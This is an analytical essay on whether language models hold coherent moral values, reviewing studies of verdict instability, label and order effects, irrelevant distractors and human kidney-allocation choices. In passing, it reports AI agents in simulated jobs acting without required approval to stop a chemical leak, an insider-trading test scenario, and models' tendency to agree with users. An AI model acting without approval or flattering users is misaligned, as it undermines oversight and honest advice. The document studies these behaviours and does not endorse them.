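$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

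Here $p_k$ is the share of answers that gave verdict $k$, and $K$ is 5, the number of possible verdicts. Fifteen identical answers score 0, and an equal spread over all five verdicts scores 1. A split of 14 to 1 scores about 0.15 and a split of 10 to 5 about 0.40. Average scores ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek.

A model's inconsistency on a post predicted how often later edits would flip its verdict. When the entropy of its repeated verdicts was 0.05, the fitted flip rate was 15 to 25%, depending on the model. At an entropy of 0.4, it was 35 to 55%. To avoid using the same answers in both measures, the researchers calculated entropy from 14 runs and used the remaining run as the baseline for flips. The correlations between entropy and flips were then 0.23 to 0.49, lower than the 0.37 to 0.71 in the paper's abstract. Squaring them shows that inconsistency accounted for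 roughly 5 to 24% of the variation in flips.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this pattern as a sign that the fragile cases are morally ambiguous. They may be, but the correlation would appear even if they weren't, because changes to the prompt, like random variation, flip a verdict most easily when the two options have similar scores. Suppose an edit adds 1 to the log odds of assisting the dying mother. If the model was evenly split, the probability of assisting rises from 50% to 73%. If it refused 99% of the time, the probability of assisting rises only from 1% to about 3%.

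The scores may be close because the moral considerations balance, or because the model never learned anything that bears on the case, so neither option has an advantage. The absence reading therefore predicts the same correlation as the ambiguity reading. To show that a post is morally ambiguous, we would need evidence other than the unstable verdicts, such as disagreement among people.

The study also tested four models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and changes of procedure still flipped 19.4% of their verdicts. Three of these models make their reasoning visible. When one of the three rechecked its conclusion on a post, the others did so on the same post 85.2% of the time. Verdicts matched across procedures for 37.9% of the posts where the models rechecked under every procedure, and for 76.2% of the posts where they never did.

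The ambiguity reading, unlike the simple noise reading, predicts that signs of doubt will cluster on the unstable cases. But the models may also only appear to deliberate. QwQ-32B, which often interrupted itself with "but wait", was the least stable of the four models, and the researchers found that it cycled through the alternatives without resolving anything.

### Labels and positions

Some changes to a prompt are so slight that they give no moral reason for a different verdict. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave each model 50,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The models ran at temperature 0.6. When they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", 53% of Llama 2 7B's choices changed, as did 38% of Mistral 7B's, 36% of Llama 3 8B's and 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's.

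The study doesn't report a noise floor for these figures, but its other edits give a rough idea of one. For the 70B model, adding separators between the parts of the prompt or turning the last instruction into a question changed about 11% of choices. If we treat that as an upper limit on noise, relabelling adds about nine points. For Llama 3 8B, the separators alone changed 28% of choices, so most of the 36% that changed with relabelling may be noise.

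Llama 2 7B shows the clearest systematic effect. When one version of the prompt combined the new labels with an instruction never to begin an answer with "I", 97% of the model's choices changed, whereas random guessing would have changed only half. The model had mostly picked "Case 1" under the original labels, but it always picked "(B)" with this prompt.

Oh and Demberg also included a control with an obvious answer, in which the car could kill the pedestrians or spare them. Llama 2 chose to spare them 91% of the time with the "Case" labels, but only 53% of the time with the letters. The question with letters therefore didn't work as a measurement, and we can infer little from the answers about whether Llama 2 distinguishes killing from sparing or has moral preferences at all.

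If a label or position effect is moderate, the model's underlying preference can still be recovered. Suppose that, without any position effect, a model would choose to refuse 70% of the time, which is log odds of 0.85. Suppose also that putting refusal first raises its log odds by 1 and putting it second lowers them by 1. The model then refuses 86% of the time when refusal comes first and 46% when it comes second. The majority verdict changes with the order, but the average of the two log odds is still 0.85. If the position effect is so strong that the model always picks the same position, the preference can't be recovered.

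Researchers who don't balance the order of the options can mistake an order effect for a moral value. Oh and Demberg found this flaw in an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, whose procedure put the option favouring pets over people in "Case 1" about three times as often as in "Case 2". A model that tended to choose "Case 1" would therefore appear more inclined to save pets. With balanced data, several of the apparent preferences disappeared, although Llama 3.1 70B still fairly consistently chose to save more lives and to save humans over pets. Unbalanced order can also mislead researchers who ask models to rank moral principles.

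Oh and Demberg conclude that even the larger models fail at moral reasoning, because they follow the instructions in clear cases and become inconsistent only in dilemmas. The 70B model spared the pedestrians 99.7% of the time with the original labels and 97.7% with letters. But a model with settled values would show the same pattern if some dilemmas were close calls. The 70B model's results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit an inability to weigh values. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the label effects may differ in size in current systems.

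### One option or six

Answer formats also differ in how many options they offer. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, had GPT-4o write 1,079 dilemmas with six possible responses each, one for each of six values from moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. They then showed the models one, two, three or all six responses. The models were answering a different question each time, although the researchers call these versions rephrasings.

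GPT-4o accepted the sanctity response in 83% of dilemmas when it was the only response offered, and chose it in 7% when it was one of six. Jotautaitė and colleagues count this as an inconsistency. In one of their dilemmas, a manager finds a security flaw in the company's software. The care response is to tell the affected users at once, and the sanctity response is to stop all other projects and clean up the code. Someone could approve of both responses and still choose the care response over the sanctity one.

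A fairer test compares the model's relative preferences across the two formats. GPT-4o chose care over sanctity in 76% of direct comparisons. In the six-way format, it chose care in 29% of dilemmas and sanctity in 7%, so care's share of the two was about 81%. Care's share against loyalty was 87% in direct comparisons and 88% in the six-way format. The preference between care and fairness reversed, however. GPT-4o chose care in 60% of direct comparisons, but in the six-way format it chose fairness more often, by 33% to 29%.

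These are averages over all the dilemmas, so they can't show whether GPT-4o reversed its choice on any particular one. Adding options can also split support among similar responses without any change in the model's values. The results for Llama 3 70B are harder to reconcile, because it picked authority more often than any other value in the six-way format but accepted care, liberty and sanctity more often than authority when it saw one response at a time.

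### Irrelevant stories in clear cases

Noise or ambiguity could still explain most of these effects, because they occur in close cases or change the meaning of the question. If an irrelevant detail changed the verdict in a clear case, both explanations would be much harder to defend, because noise rarely reverses a wide gap and a clear case isn't ambiguous.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They used MoralChoice, Scherrer and colleagues' survey of clear and ambiguous scenarios, and placed an unrelated short story before each scenario. In one neutral story, you brush out a complicated hairdo after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The scenario then begins with "Later". The researchers read the token probabilities directly and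 averaged over both orders of the options, which removes sampling noise and most of any position effect.

They measured the probability of the action that follows a common moral rule, as a share of the combined probability of the two actions:

| Model | Clear: no story | Clear: neutral | Clear: unpleasant | Ambiguous: no story | Ambiguous: neutral | Ambiguous: unpleasant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
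| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 63.8% | 65.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 70.9% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

The abstract reports shifts of over 30% even in unambiguous scenarios. That figure comes from Llama 3.2 3B alone, whose score fell by about 30 percentage points, or 31% of its starting value. A neutral story lowered the score by about 20 points, so the unpleasant content accounts for only about nine. A small model may lose track of the question when several hundred characters of unrelated text come first. If so, its verdicts become less reliable, but we learn little about its values from the drop.

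Qwen3 4B is better evidence of a moral effect. A neutral story slightly raised its score, while an unpleasant one lowered it by 12 points in clear scenarios, so distraction alone can't explain the drop. In ambiguous scenarios, the unpleasant story lowered the score by only 2.5 points. If the story gave every verdict the same push, the ambiguous scenarios should have moved more, because their options are closer together. Some of the difference may be an artefact of averaging, since pushes in opposite directions cancel and ambiguous scenarios leave room for both. But neither sampling noise nor moral ambiguity accounts for the 12-point drop in clear scenarios.

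Alternatively, Qwen may have misread the question. The prompt asks "Which of the following would you do?", and in the reasoning that Shaw and colleagues examined, Qwen considered whether the earlier experience had put the user in a bad mood. It was predicting what an irritated person would do. On a subset of 50 clear scenarios, the unpleasant stories lowered its score from 95.5% to 88.0% when it answered immediately, but only from 99.4% to 98.2% when it could reason first. Even if it did misread the question, a verdict about right and wrong shouldn't depend on such a prediction, and a model that switches so easily from moral judgment to prediction has less robust values than its 98% score suggested.

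GPT-4.1's score in clear scenarios fell by one point, and the change in ambiguous ones was too small to distinguish from zero. The three models with larger drops have three or four billion parameters, but within their families, size had no consistent effect on sensitivity. The experiment is therefore evidence that some small models lack settled values, while GPT-4.1's results are close to what a model with settled values would produce.

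## Dilemmas on which people are unstable too

People also change their answers to hard moral questions. If a model wavers on the same questions as people, and for similar reasons, its inconsistency may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than a lack of values. Much of the evidence about people comes from hypothetical decisions about who should receive a donated kidney, which researchers can make easier or harder by changing the patients' details.

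### What makes a moral choice hard

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant and patient B would gain 20, but B has waited two years longer. Someone might choose A one day and B the next for any of several reasons.

The two claims may be almost equally strong. A slight change in mood or attention can then reverse a person's choice even though their values stay the same.

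The person may also be unsure how to weigh a year of life against a year of waiting, which is a form of moral uncertainty. They might think that one patient has a much stronger claim without knowing which, and change their answer whenever a different consideration seems more important.

Or the claims may be incomparable, meaning that neither is stronger and they aren't equally strong. There may be no fact about how much time waited would offset a given gain in life. The person's values then leave the choice open, and the person may pick by whim, habit or coin toss.

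Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell ties from incomparability. Here the test adds a patient A+, who is exactly like A but would gain 26 years. A+ has a stronger claim than A. If A and B had equally strong claims, A+ would also have a stronger claim than B. But someone who can't decide between A and B may still be unable to decide between A+ and B, despite the extra year. If they are right that A+ has no stronger claim than B, then A and B are not tied.

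Caspar Hare, in *Take the Sugar* (2010), calls preferences of this kind insensitive to mild sweetening. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the test to argue that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. Parity and incomparability have the same consequence for repeated choices, because in both cases neither option is better.

One objection is that the person may not know how A compares with B. If they think A's claim might be much stronger or much weaker, one more year won't settle which claim is stronger. Insensitivity to a small improvement is therefore evidence against a tie, but it doesn't establish incomparability.

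The test also works with choice probabilities. Suppose a language model picks A+ over A 99% of the time and splits evenly between A and B. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score, so the even split means A and B have the same score, and the language model should also pick A+ over B 99% of the time. If it splits about evenly between A+ and B instead, a near-tie between fixed scores can't explain its choices.

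Moral uncertainty can explain them. Suppose the model prioritizes life gained in half of its answers and waiting time in the other half. It will nearly always pick A+ over A, since they differ only in the extra year. But it will pick A+ over B only when it prioritizes life gained, which is still half the time.

Related cases can help to separate moral uncertainty from incomparability. If a morally uncertain person gives priority to life gained one day, they should do so for every pair of patients they see that day, so their answers should change together when their view changes. Choices between incomparable patients needn't change together.

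| Source of difficulty | Repeats of one pair | After a small improvement | Related pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-tie | Close to an even split | The improved option usually wins | Answers to close pairs vary independently |
| Moral uncertainty | The split depends on how often each consideration has priority | Little change | Answers change together |
| Incomparability | Any split, depending on how the person picks | Little change | No particular pattern |

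None of these makes wavering inevitable. A person facing a tie can always pick the patient listed first, and a morally uncertain person can always follow the view they find more likely. Consistent answers therefore don't show that a case is easy.

### Divided groups and wavering individuals

A group can split evenly on a question while each member answers it consistently. Half might always choose A and the other half always B.

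Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). In the larger of their two studies, they recruited 82 people to compare 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten online sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed responses from the 52 people who completed at least half of the comparisons.

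For each person and pair, they calculated stability, which is the share of answers that match that person's own most common answer.

| Repeated pairs | Split across everyone's answers | Average stability of one person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three easy pairs | At least 99:1 | 99.0–99.6% |
| First hard pair | 63:37 | 85.8% |
| Second hard pair | 53:47 | 86.4% |
| Third hard pair | 72:28 | 87.9% |

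In the second hard pair, one patient would gain twice as many years of life and could work longer hours, while the other had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. The group split almost evenly, but the average person gave their usual answer 86% of the time. If everyone had tossed a coin for each of 20 answers, that average would have been about 59%. These figures imply that two answers from different people would disagree about half the time, and two answers from the same person about 20% of the time. Most of the split therefore came from people holding different views, and a smaller part from people wavering.

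Stability also varied widely between individuals. On each hard pair, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four were less than 60% stable. Only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

The natural comparison for a model that contradicts itself is one person who answers the same question repeatedly. But a model trained on text by millions of people may be more like a crowd, with a different member answering each time. If so, its split verdicts would reflect disagreement among the people who wrote the text, and wouldn't show that the model has one set of values that is finely balanced on the case.

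### Why people change their answers

Carelessness explains little of the wavering in the kidney study. People were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials with the repeated pairs. On the hard pairs, they also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds compared with six when they kept to it.

Near-ties between patients explain more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, which gave each feature a weight and each patient a priority score. People were less stable when the two patients' scores were close. On the hard pairs, stability and the gap in scores had a correlation of 0.43. The correlation is partly circular because the researchers also used the repeated pairs to fit the weights, so a person who wavered on a pair would tend to get close scores for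 it.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by fitting the weights only to the other comparisons. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart. Six pairs again appeared twice per session. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time, compared with 34 to 38% for someone tossing a coin over as many repeats. They were steadiest on the two pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. People were again less stable on pairs whose scores were close, as were people who drew on more features.

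Moral uncertainty would show up as weights that change from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues looked for this by fitting a separate statistical model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for millions of possible pairs. Models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people on 73.4%. Models of an imaginary person who followed one rule perfectly would have agreed on only 88.6%, because 60 answers aren't enough to recover a rule exactly.

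Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide. But the imaginary person's answers have no random variation. Someone with fixed weights and some random variation would also fall short of 88.6%, so the comparison doesn't separate changing weights from noise.

Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of change. Agreement between a person's session models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Random variation around fixed weights wouldn't depend on how many days had passed, so some people's weights probably drifted.

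The same study grouped people by how stable their answers and fitted weights were. In one group of 55, answers to the repeated pairs varied while the weights stayed fairly steady, as near-ties would produce. For another 153 people, both the answers and the weights were unstable. Moral uncertainty could explain this, but so could careless answering, and these people did spend less time per choice than the group of 55. Neither kidney study included slightly improved versions of the repeated pairs, so neither can show whether people treat some patients as incomparable.

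People also waver on dilemmas that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20% of participants reversed their verdict when asked again about dilemmas that involved sacrificing some people to save others.

The best comparison for everyday conflicts is *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 2,159 people dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used to test language models. A control group judged each dilemma, selected topics for it without seeing anyone else's opinion, and judged it again. In 5.3% of cases, they changed their verdict or became less confident in it. People can remember what they said a few minutes earlier, so this figure probably understates how much they would waver over several days.

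### Whether models waver on the same questions

Moore and colleagues (2024) reported the closest match so far between human and model inconsistency. They found that people and the chat version of Llama 3 were inconsistent on similar topics. Across controversial American topics, people averaged 0.29 on the study's inconsistency scale and Llama 3 averaged 0.19, so the model appeared more consistent.

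The two averages aren't comparable, however, because the researchers had probabilities for the model but only single answers from people. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to "yes" on each of five related questions. Its inconsistency score is zero, because the five probabilities are identical. A person with the same leanings who answers each question once will often give a mixture of yes and no, and will score as inconsistent. Comparing which topics produce inconsistency is more informative, but the questions were related rather than repeated, so some of the inconsistency may come from real differences between them.

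On everyday dilemmas, models often settle on one verdict where people disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, each with verdicts from an average of 32 commenters, and rewrote them to remove signs of their source. They then asked ten models for as many verdicts per dilemma as people had given. When nearly all commenters agreed, the models' proportions of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" verdicts were similar to the commenters'. When commenters split about evenly, the GPT models' proportions differed from the commenters' by about 34 percentage points on average. The models often gave the same verdict on a dilemma almost every time they were asked, usually "acceptable".

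Russo and colleagues treat this gap as a failure to capture the range of human opinion. The gap doesn't show that the models waver less than a person would. If the commenters are split exactly evenly, a gap of 34 points means the model gives one verdict 84% of the time. The average person gave their usual answer about as often on the hard kidney pairs. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the models' results look more like one person's answers than a group's.

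Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, also compare models with a crowd. They presented each model with 14 pairs of kidney patients 60 times at temperature 1. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 6.2% of answers differed from the model's own majority choice, while 17.3% of people's answers differed from the human majority. They present this as a contrast between human variability and AI determinism.

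A single person might be about as consistent as the models. In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differed in only one feature, such as age. Suppose a person wavers on those nine as rarely as people did on Boerstler's easy pairs, and on the other five as often as people did on the hard ones. About 5% of that person's answers would then go against their own usual choice, which is within the range for the models. This estimate is rough, because some single-feature pairs may be hard, but it suggests that the 17.3% figure mostly reflects disagreement between people.

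The study's results on indecision don't have this problem, since each person can express indecision. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it far more often than the models did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. The models still rarely took the option when the researchers tried other wordings, including "Both patients are too similar", which would suit a near-tie, and "I need more information", which would suit uncertainty.

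This counts against the ambiguity reading, which predicts that a model will express doubt about close cases when it can. But training may have taught the models to give a definite answer whenever someone asks them to choose. In that case, they would avoid the coin whether or not the options were close.

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had used the coin option. The models never chose the coin before this training. Afterwards they did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person whose decision they were meant to predict had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin. The models learned to express indecision but learned little about when people are undecided. Some of their errors may be unavoidable, though, because a person who flips a coin today might choose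 a patient tomorrow.

*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters to choose between two actions in 1,613 dilemmas, ten times each, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 1. Llama 3 8B changed its answer at least once on 29% of the dilemmas, Qwen2.5 7B on 27%, Mistral 7B on 0.4%, and GLM4 9B on none. The rates for Llama and Qwen could reflect only slight instability on each dilemma, since a model that gave its usual answer 96.6% of the time on every dilemma would also change its answer at least once in ten tries on 29% of them.

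The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers would change. Across the dilemmas, its correlation with consistency ranged from −0.06 to 0.30, depending on the model and on whether the question was about values or actions. On a 40-item questionnaire about personal values, it ranged from −0.36 to 0.28. If answers changed because certain cases were close for the models, and stated confidence reflected this accurately, the correlations should have been clearly positive. In Boerstler's study of people, response time on a hard pair was also only weakly correlated with stability (−0.16).

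The answer format also had a large effect. GLM4 9B never changed its choice of action in the dilemmas, but it changed at least one answer in ten on every item of the questionnaire, where it rated how closely it resembled a described person on a six-point scale. A finer scale makes small changes visible, so the result doesn't mean that GLM4 has firmer values when values conflict. A high flip rate alone therefore doesn't show that a question is morally hard.

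### Whether "people waver too" is a defence

People who give their usual answer 99% of the time on easy kidney pairs and 86% on hard ones plainly have values, so a model with the same pattern can't be said to lack values just because it sometimes contradicts itself. Defenders of models might also claim that the wavering is reasonable, but for that to be true, models would have to waver on the same cases as people, for the same reasons, and those reasons would have to be good.

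There is little evidence so far that models and people waver on the same cases. Moore and colleagues found a partial match, but on related questions. The Reddit and kidney studies compared models with crowds, and a dilemma that divides a crowd may not make any individual waver. Dickerson and colleagues came close to a direct test when they gave models the pairs that Boerstler's participants had answered repeatedly. The models agreed with people on the easy pairs and often favoured the less popular patient on the hard ones. This disagreement is small when the popular patient has 53% of the answers. A better test would compare how stable each person and each model is on every pair, shuffling positions and features the same way for both.

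People and models give inconsistent verdicts for some of the same reasons. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who learned how divided others were weakened their judgment in 15.9% of cases, three times the rate in the control group. The same information made others more confident. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models are also sensitive to reports of what others think. The reasoning models they tested rechecked conclusions more on posts that drew unstable verdicts, much as people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice.

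Models also change their verdicts for reasons that have no close human parallel in these studies. The kidney researchers shuffled the patients' positions every time, and people still gave their usual answer on easy pairs about 99% of the time. When Du and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, Llama 3 8B matched its original choice of action in only 45% of dilemmas, and it tended to pick whichever option came second. These changes mostly reflected position, so they are not evidence that the model had weighed two strong claims and found them close. Unrelated stories also changed small models' verdicts in clear cases, which supports the same conclusion. Larger models are often less sensitive to such changes, so this objection applies to some models much more than to others.

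Even when people and models waver for the same reasons, the wavering may be a mistake in both. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those that follow from reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or distraction. Researchers often can't tell the two apart from choices alone. For example, many participants relied more heavily on their most important feature as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about or perhaps because they wanted to finish sooner.

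Inconsistent choices are easiest to excuse when the options are nearly tied. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently on different days and still follow a stable strategy.

Moral uncertainty is a weaker excuse. Suppose a model is 70% confident that refusing to help the dying mother is right, and its confidence is accurate. If it always refuses, it has a 70% chance of giving the right verdict. If it refuses 70% of the time and assists 30% of the time, the chance falls to

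$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

Considering the stakes might favour assisting instead, but it would still normally favour one answer over a random mixture. A model can state its uncertainty. Giving contradictory verdicts to different people does not convey it, because each person sees only one verdict.

When two options are incomparable, either choice is permissible, but some sequences of choices are not. Suppose a committee assigns the kidney to A+, then switches to B, then to A. If A and A+ are both incomparable with B, each switch looks permissible on its own, but together they move the kidney from A+ to A, who has a weaker claim. People who face incomparable options therefore have some reason to stick to a choice once they have made it.

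The number of people a model advises also matters. If a thousand families ask about the same dilemma and the model splits 70:30, about 300 will get the opposite advice from the rest, with nothing in their circumstances to explain the difference. A lottery can be fair when patients have equal claims to the same kidney, but these families aren't competing for anything, so fairness gives no reason to answer them at random.

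Russo and colleagues and Dickerson and colleagues both want models to reflect the range of human judgment. If a model does this by varying its verdicts, it can't also be as consistent as a person. To reproduce the 53:47 split on the second hard kidney pair, it would have to depart from its usual answer 47% of the time, whereas the average participant did so 14% of the time. A model could avoid this conflict by telling every user that people are almost evenly divided, and giving the same verdict each time or none at all.

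## What it would mean for a model to have no coherent values

A model that sometimes helps a dying mother and sometimes refuses may have values that it applies badly, or it may have none. People who say it has none can mean several things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

### Four ways to lack values

The strongest claim is that a model has no stable dispositions, so nothing about how it weighs suffering against killing carries over from one wording of a question to the next, let alone to a new case. If so, irrelevant changes should alter its verdicts even in clear cases. But when Shaw and colleagues added an unrelated story before clear scenarios, GPT-4.1's verdicts barely changed, so for that model the claim is false as a general statement.

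A model might instead have stable dispositions that don't fit any ranking. For example, its verdicts on the three military targets might form the same cycle under every wording and in nearly every repeat, which would make them predictable. The evidence for this claim is a higher rate of cycles than sampling noise would produce.

A model might also have many sets of values, like the chooser in Wasson and colleagues' example who draws one of several rankings each time. It might answer like a hospice doctor who supports assisted dying in some conversations and like a priest who opposes it in others. Its verdicts on related questions should then change together, and telling the model which role to take should remove much of the variation.

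Finally, a model might give good, consistent verdicts without weighing any moral considerations. If it had memorised the approved answer to every published dilemma, it would pass any test that repeats or rewords those dilemmas, and its answers might fit a ranking. To detect this, researchers would need unfamiliar cases in which one morally relevant fact changes, or a way to identify what produces the verdict inside the model.

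### The argument from inconsistency

The simplest argument for the absence reading runs as follows:

1. A model has values only if it gives the same verdict in morally equivalent cases.
2. Language models give different verdicts in morally equivalent cases.
3. So language models don't have values.

People are counterexamples to premise 1. A weak-willed man who lies about a missed deadline when his boss is in a bad mood may still value honesty. The comparison with a model that gives inconsistent verdicts is imperfect, though, because only the man's conduct changes. He would say on any day that lying is wrong.

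A model with no coherent values is more like a muddled person. Suppose a woman thinks it fair to tax large inheritances but outrageous to have a "death tax", and has never noticed that these are the same policy. She cares about both equal opportunity and what parents can leave their children, but she has no settled way of combining these values, so her verdict depends on which one the wording brings to mind.

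We credit a person who gives conflicting verdicts with values because she is steady on most other questions and will try to resolve the conflict if someone points it out. Researchers could give models a similar test by showing them both of their verdicts and asking them to reconsider. Since models tend to agree with the user, a revision would count as evidence of values only if it came out the same way whichever verdict the user defended.

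Philosophical accounts of desire also leave room for lapses. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for dispositionalists, whether a system has desires depends on whether its total set of behavioural dispositions is that of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold roughly that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this view to language models.

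A hypothesis can explain behaviour well without predicting every act, so occasional contradictions are compatible with either account. But if the wording of a question predicts a model's verdicts better than any values we could attribute to the model, those values explain very little.

Premise 1 is therefore more plausible in a weaker form: a model has values on a question only if its verdicts depend mainly on morally relevant features. Premise 2 then has to be stronger. Besides finding contradictions, researchers would have to show that irrelevant features dominate, in cases that really are equivalent and after allowing for the noise floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's changes of viewpoint flipped only 24% of verdicts. And a model that fails this test on assisted suicide may still have values concerning cruelty.

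### Contradictions within one school of ethics

*Incoherent by Design?* reports a contradiction rate of up to 78%, which looks like the evidence the argument needs. Nokhiz and colleagues used four scenarios, each with prompts in the spirit of deontology (which judges acts by duties), utilitarianism (by outcomes) and virtue ethics (by character). Each of the three models gave three replies per scenario and school, and the researchers compared these replies in pairs, for a total of 108 pairs across the models.

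The 78% comes from nine of those pairs, seven of which conflicted. All nine use prompts about duty and concern lying to a mother with dementia about her dead husband. Across the whole study, 19 of the 108 pairs (about 18%) conflicted.

At least one of these conflicts isn't a contradiction. The objection in one prompt is that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth. The objection in the other is that telling her the truth would put a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both prompts end with "Is this morally correct?", so the first asks about lying and the second about telling the truth. Llama 3.1 8B hedged both times, and both replies described the lie as possibly compassionate. Nokhiz and colleagues counted a conflict because one reply made the answer depend on motives and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against harm, but a person could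 say both without contradiction.

Another conflict comes closer to a reversal. Llama endorsed spreading library funds evenly when told that rural branches would gain more than city users would lose. When told in a different prompt that even funding would reduce total library use, it called favouring the busy branches possibly justifiable. A utilitarian should respond to that difference, because the predicted outcomes have changed. The prompts also never named a school of ethics, so a model that mixed duties with consequences wasn't breaking a commitment.

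These results suggest that small models follow the emphasis of a leading question. That is a weakness in an adviser, but it is far from enough to show that the models have no moral dispositions.

### Agents whose verdicts depend on a paraphrase

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran a much stronger test. They gave nine recent models simulated jobs in which each had to decide whether to take one action. An agent at an industrial site can stop a chemical leak without the required approval. A support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. An agent at a financial firm can answer a question about data policy or only send a link. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, keeping the moral facts and numbers the same, and raised the stakes across five levels. Each model faced all 25 combinations of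 paraphrase and stakes 100 times at temperature 0.7.

With 100 runs per combination, sampling noise is small. If a model had a 50% chance of acting under each of the five paraphrases, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 12 percentage points on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they differed by 99 points at one level of stakes, so it nearly always acted under one paraphrase and almost never under another.

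| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Dearer plan | Largest spread between paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 points |
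| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

The scores combine four measures. Stability is high when paraphrasing a scenario doesn't change the model's choices. Monotonicity is high when the rate of acting doesn't move back and forth as the stakes rise, and decisiveness is high when that rate is far from 50%. Pareto viability is how often the model takes the option that everyone affected prefers and the rules allow, in scenarios altered to include such an option.

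The spreads are good evidence that wording can outweigh everything else in a particular dilemma. But they are worst cases, picked from 15 combinations of scenario and stakes per model, and the dilemmas were designed to be close, with two defensible options each. A model that switches sharply between verdicts can go from 1% to 99% when a small push moves its stance across zero. The size of the push needed varies by model. For that swing, a model with an $s$ of 0.05 would need its stance to move from −0.23 to 0.23 on Huang's scale from −1 to 1, almost a quarter of the full range. That is a large shift for a paraphrase to cause, unless the new wording also changes how much discretion the agent seems to have.

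A close call is a less plausible explanation for inconsistency in another scenario, where a simulated agent can engage in illegal insider trading. Libert and colleagues report that paraphrasing the scenario changed the rate of illegal trades by up to 88.7 points. With the original wording, however, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused in essentially every attempt at all 11 temperatures tested.

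Some results from the main experiment are hard to explain without stable dispositions. In the chemical scenario, every model that wasn't already near its ceiling intervened more often as the threatened harm grew. Claude recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension. High monotonicity alone would be weaker evidence, since a model that always acts, whatever the stakes, also gets a perfect score.

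Low scores don't always indicate missing values either. If $p$ is the share of runs in which a model acts, its decisiveness at that level of stakes is

$$D = 1 - 4p(1-p)$$

Someone who gives the same answer 86% of the time, as the average person did on the hard kidney pairs, would score only 0.52. And Claude lost marks on data policy because its preference was too firm. It kept disclosing details after the legal team reported errors in the documents and the customer asked to read the policy online.

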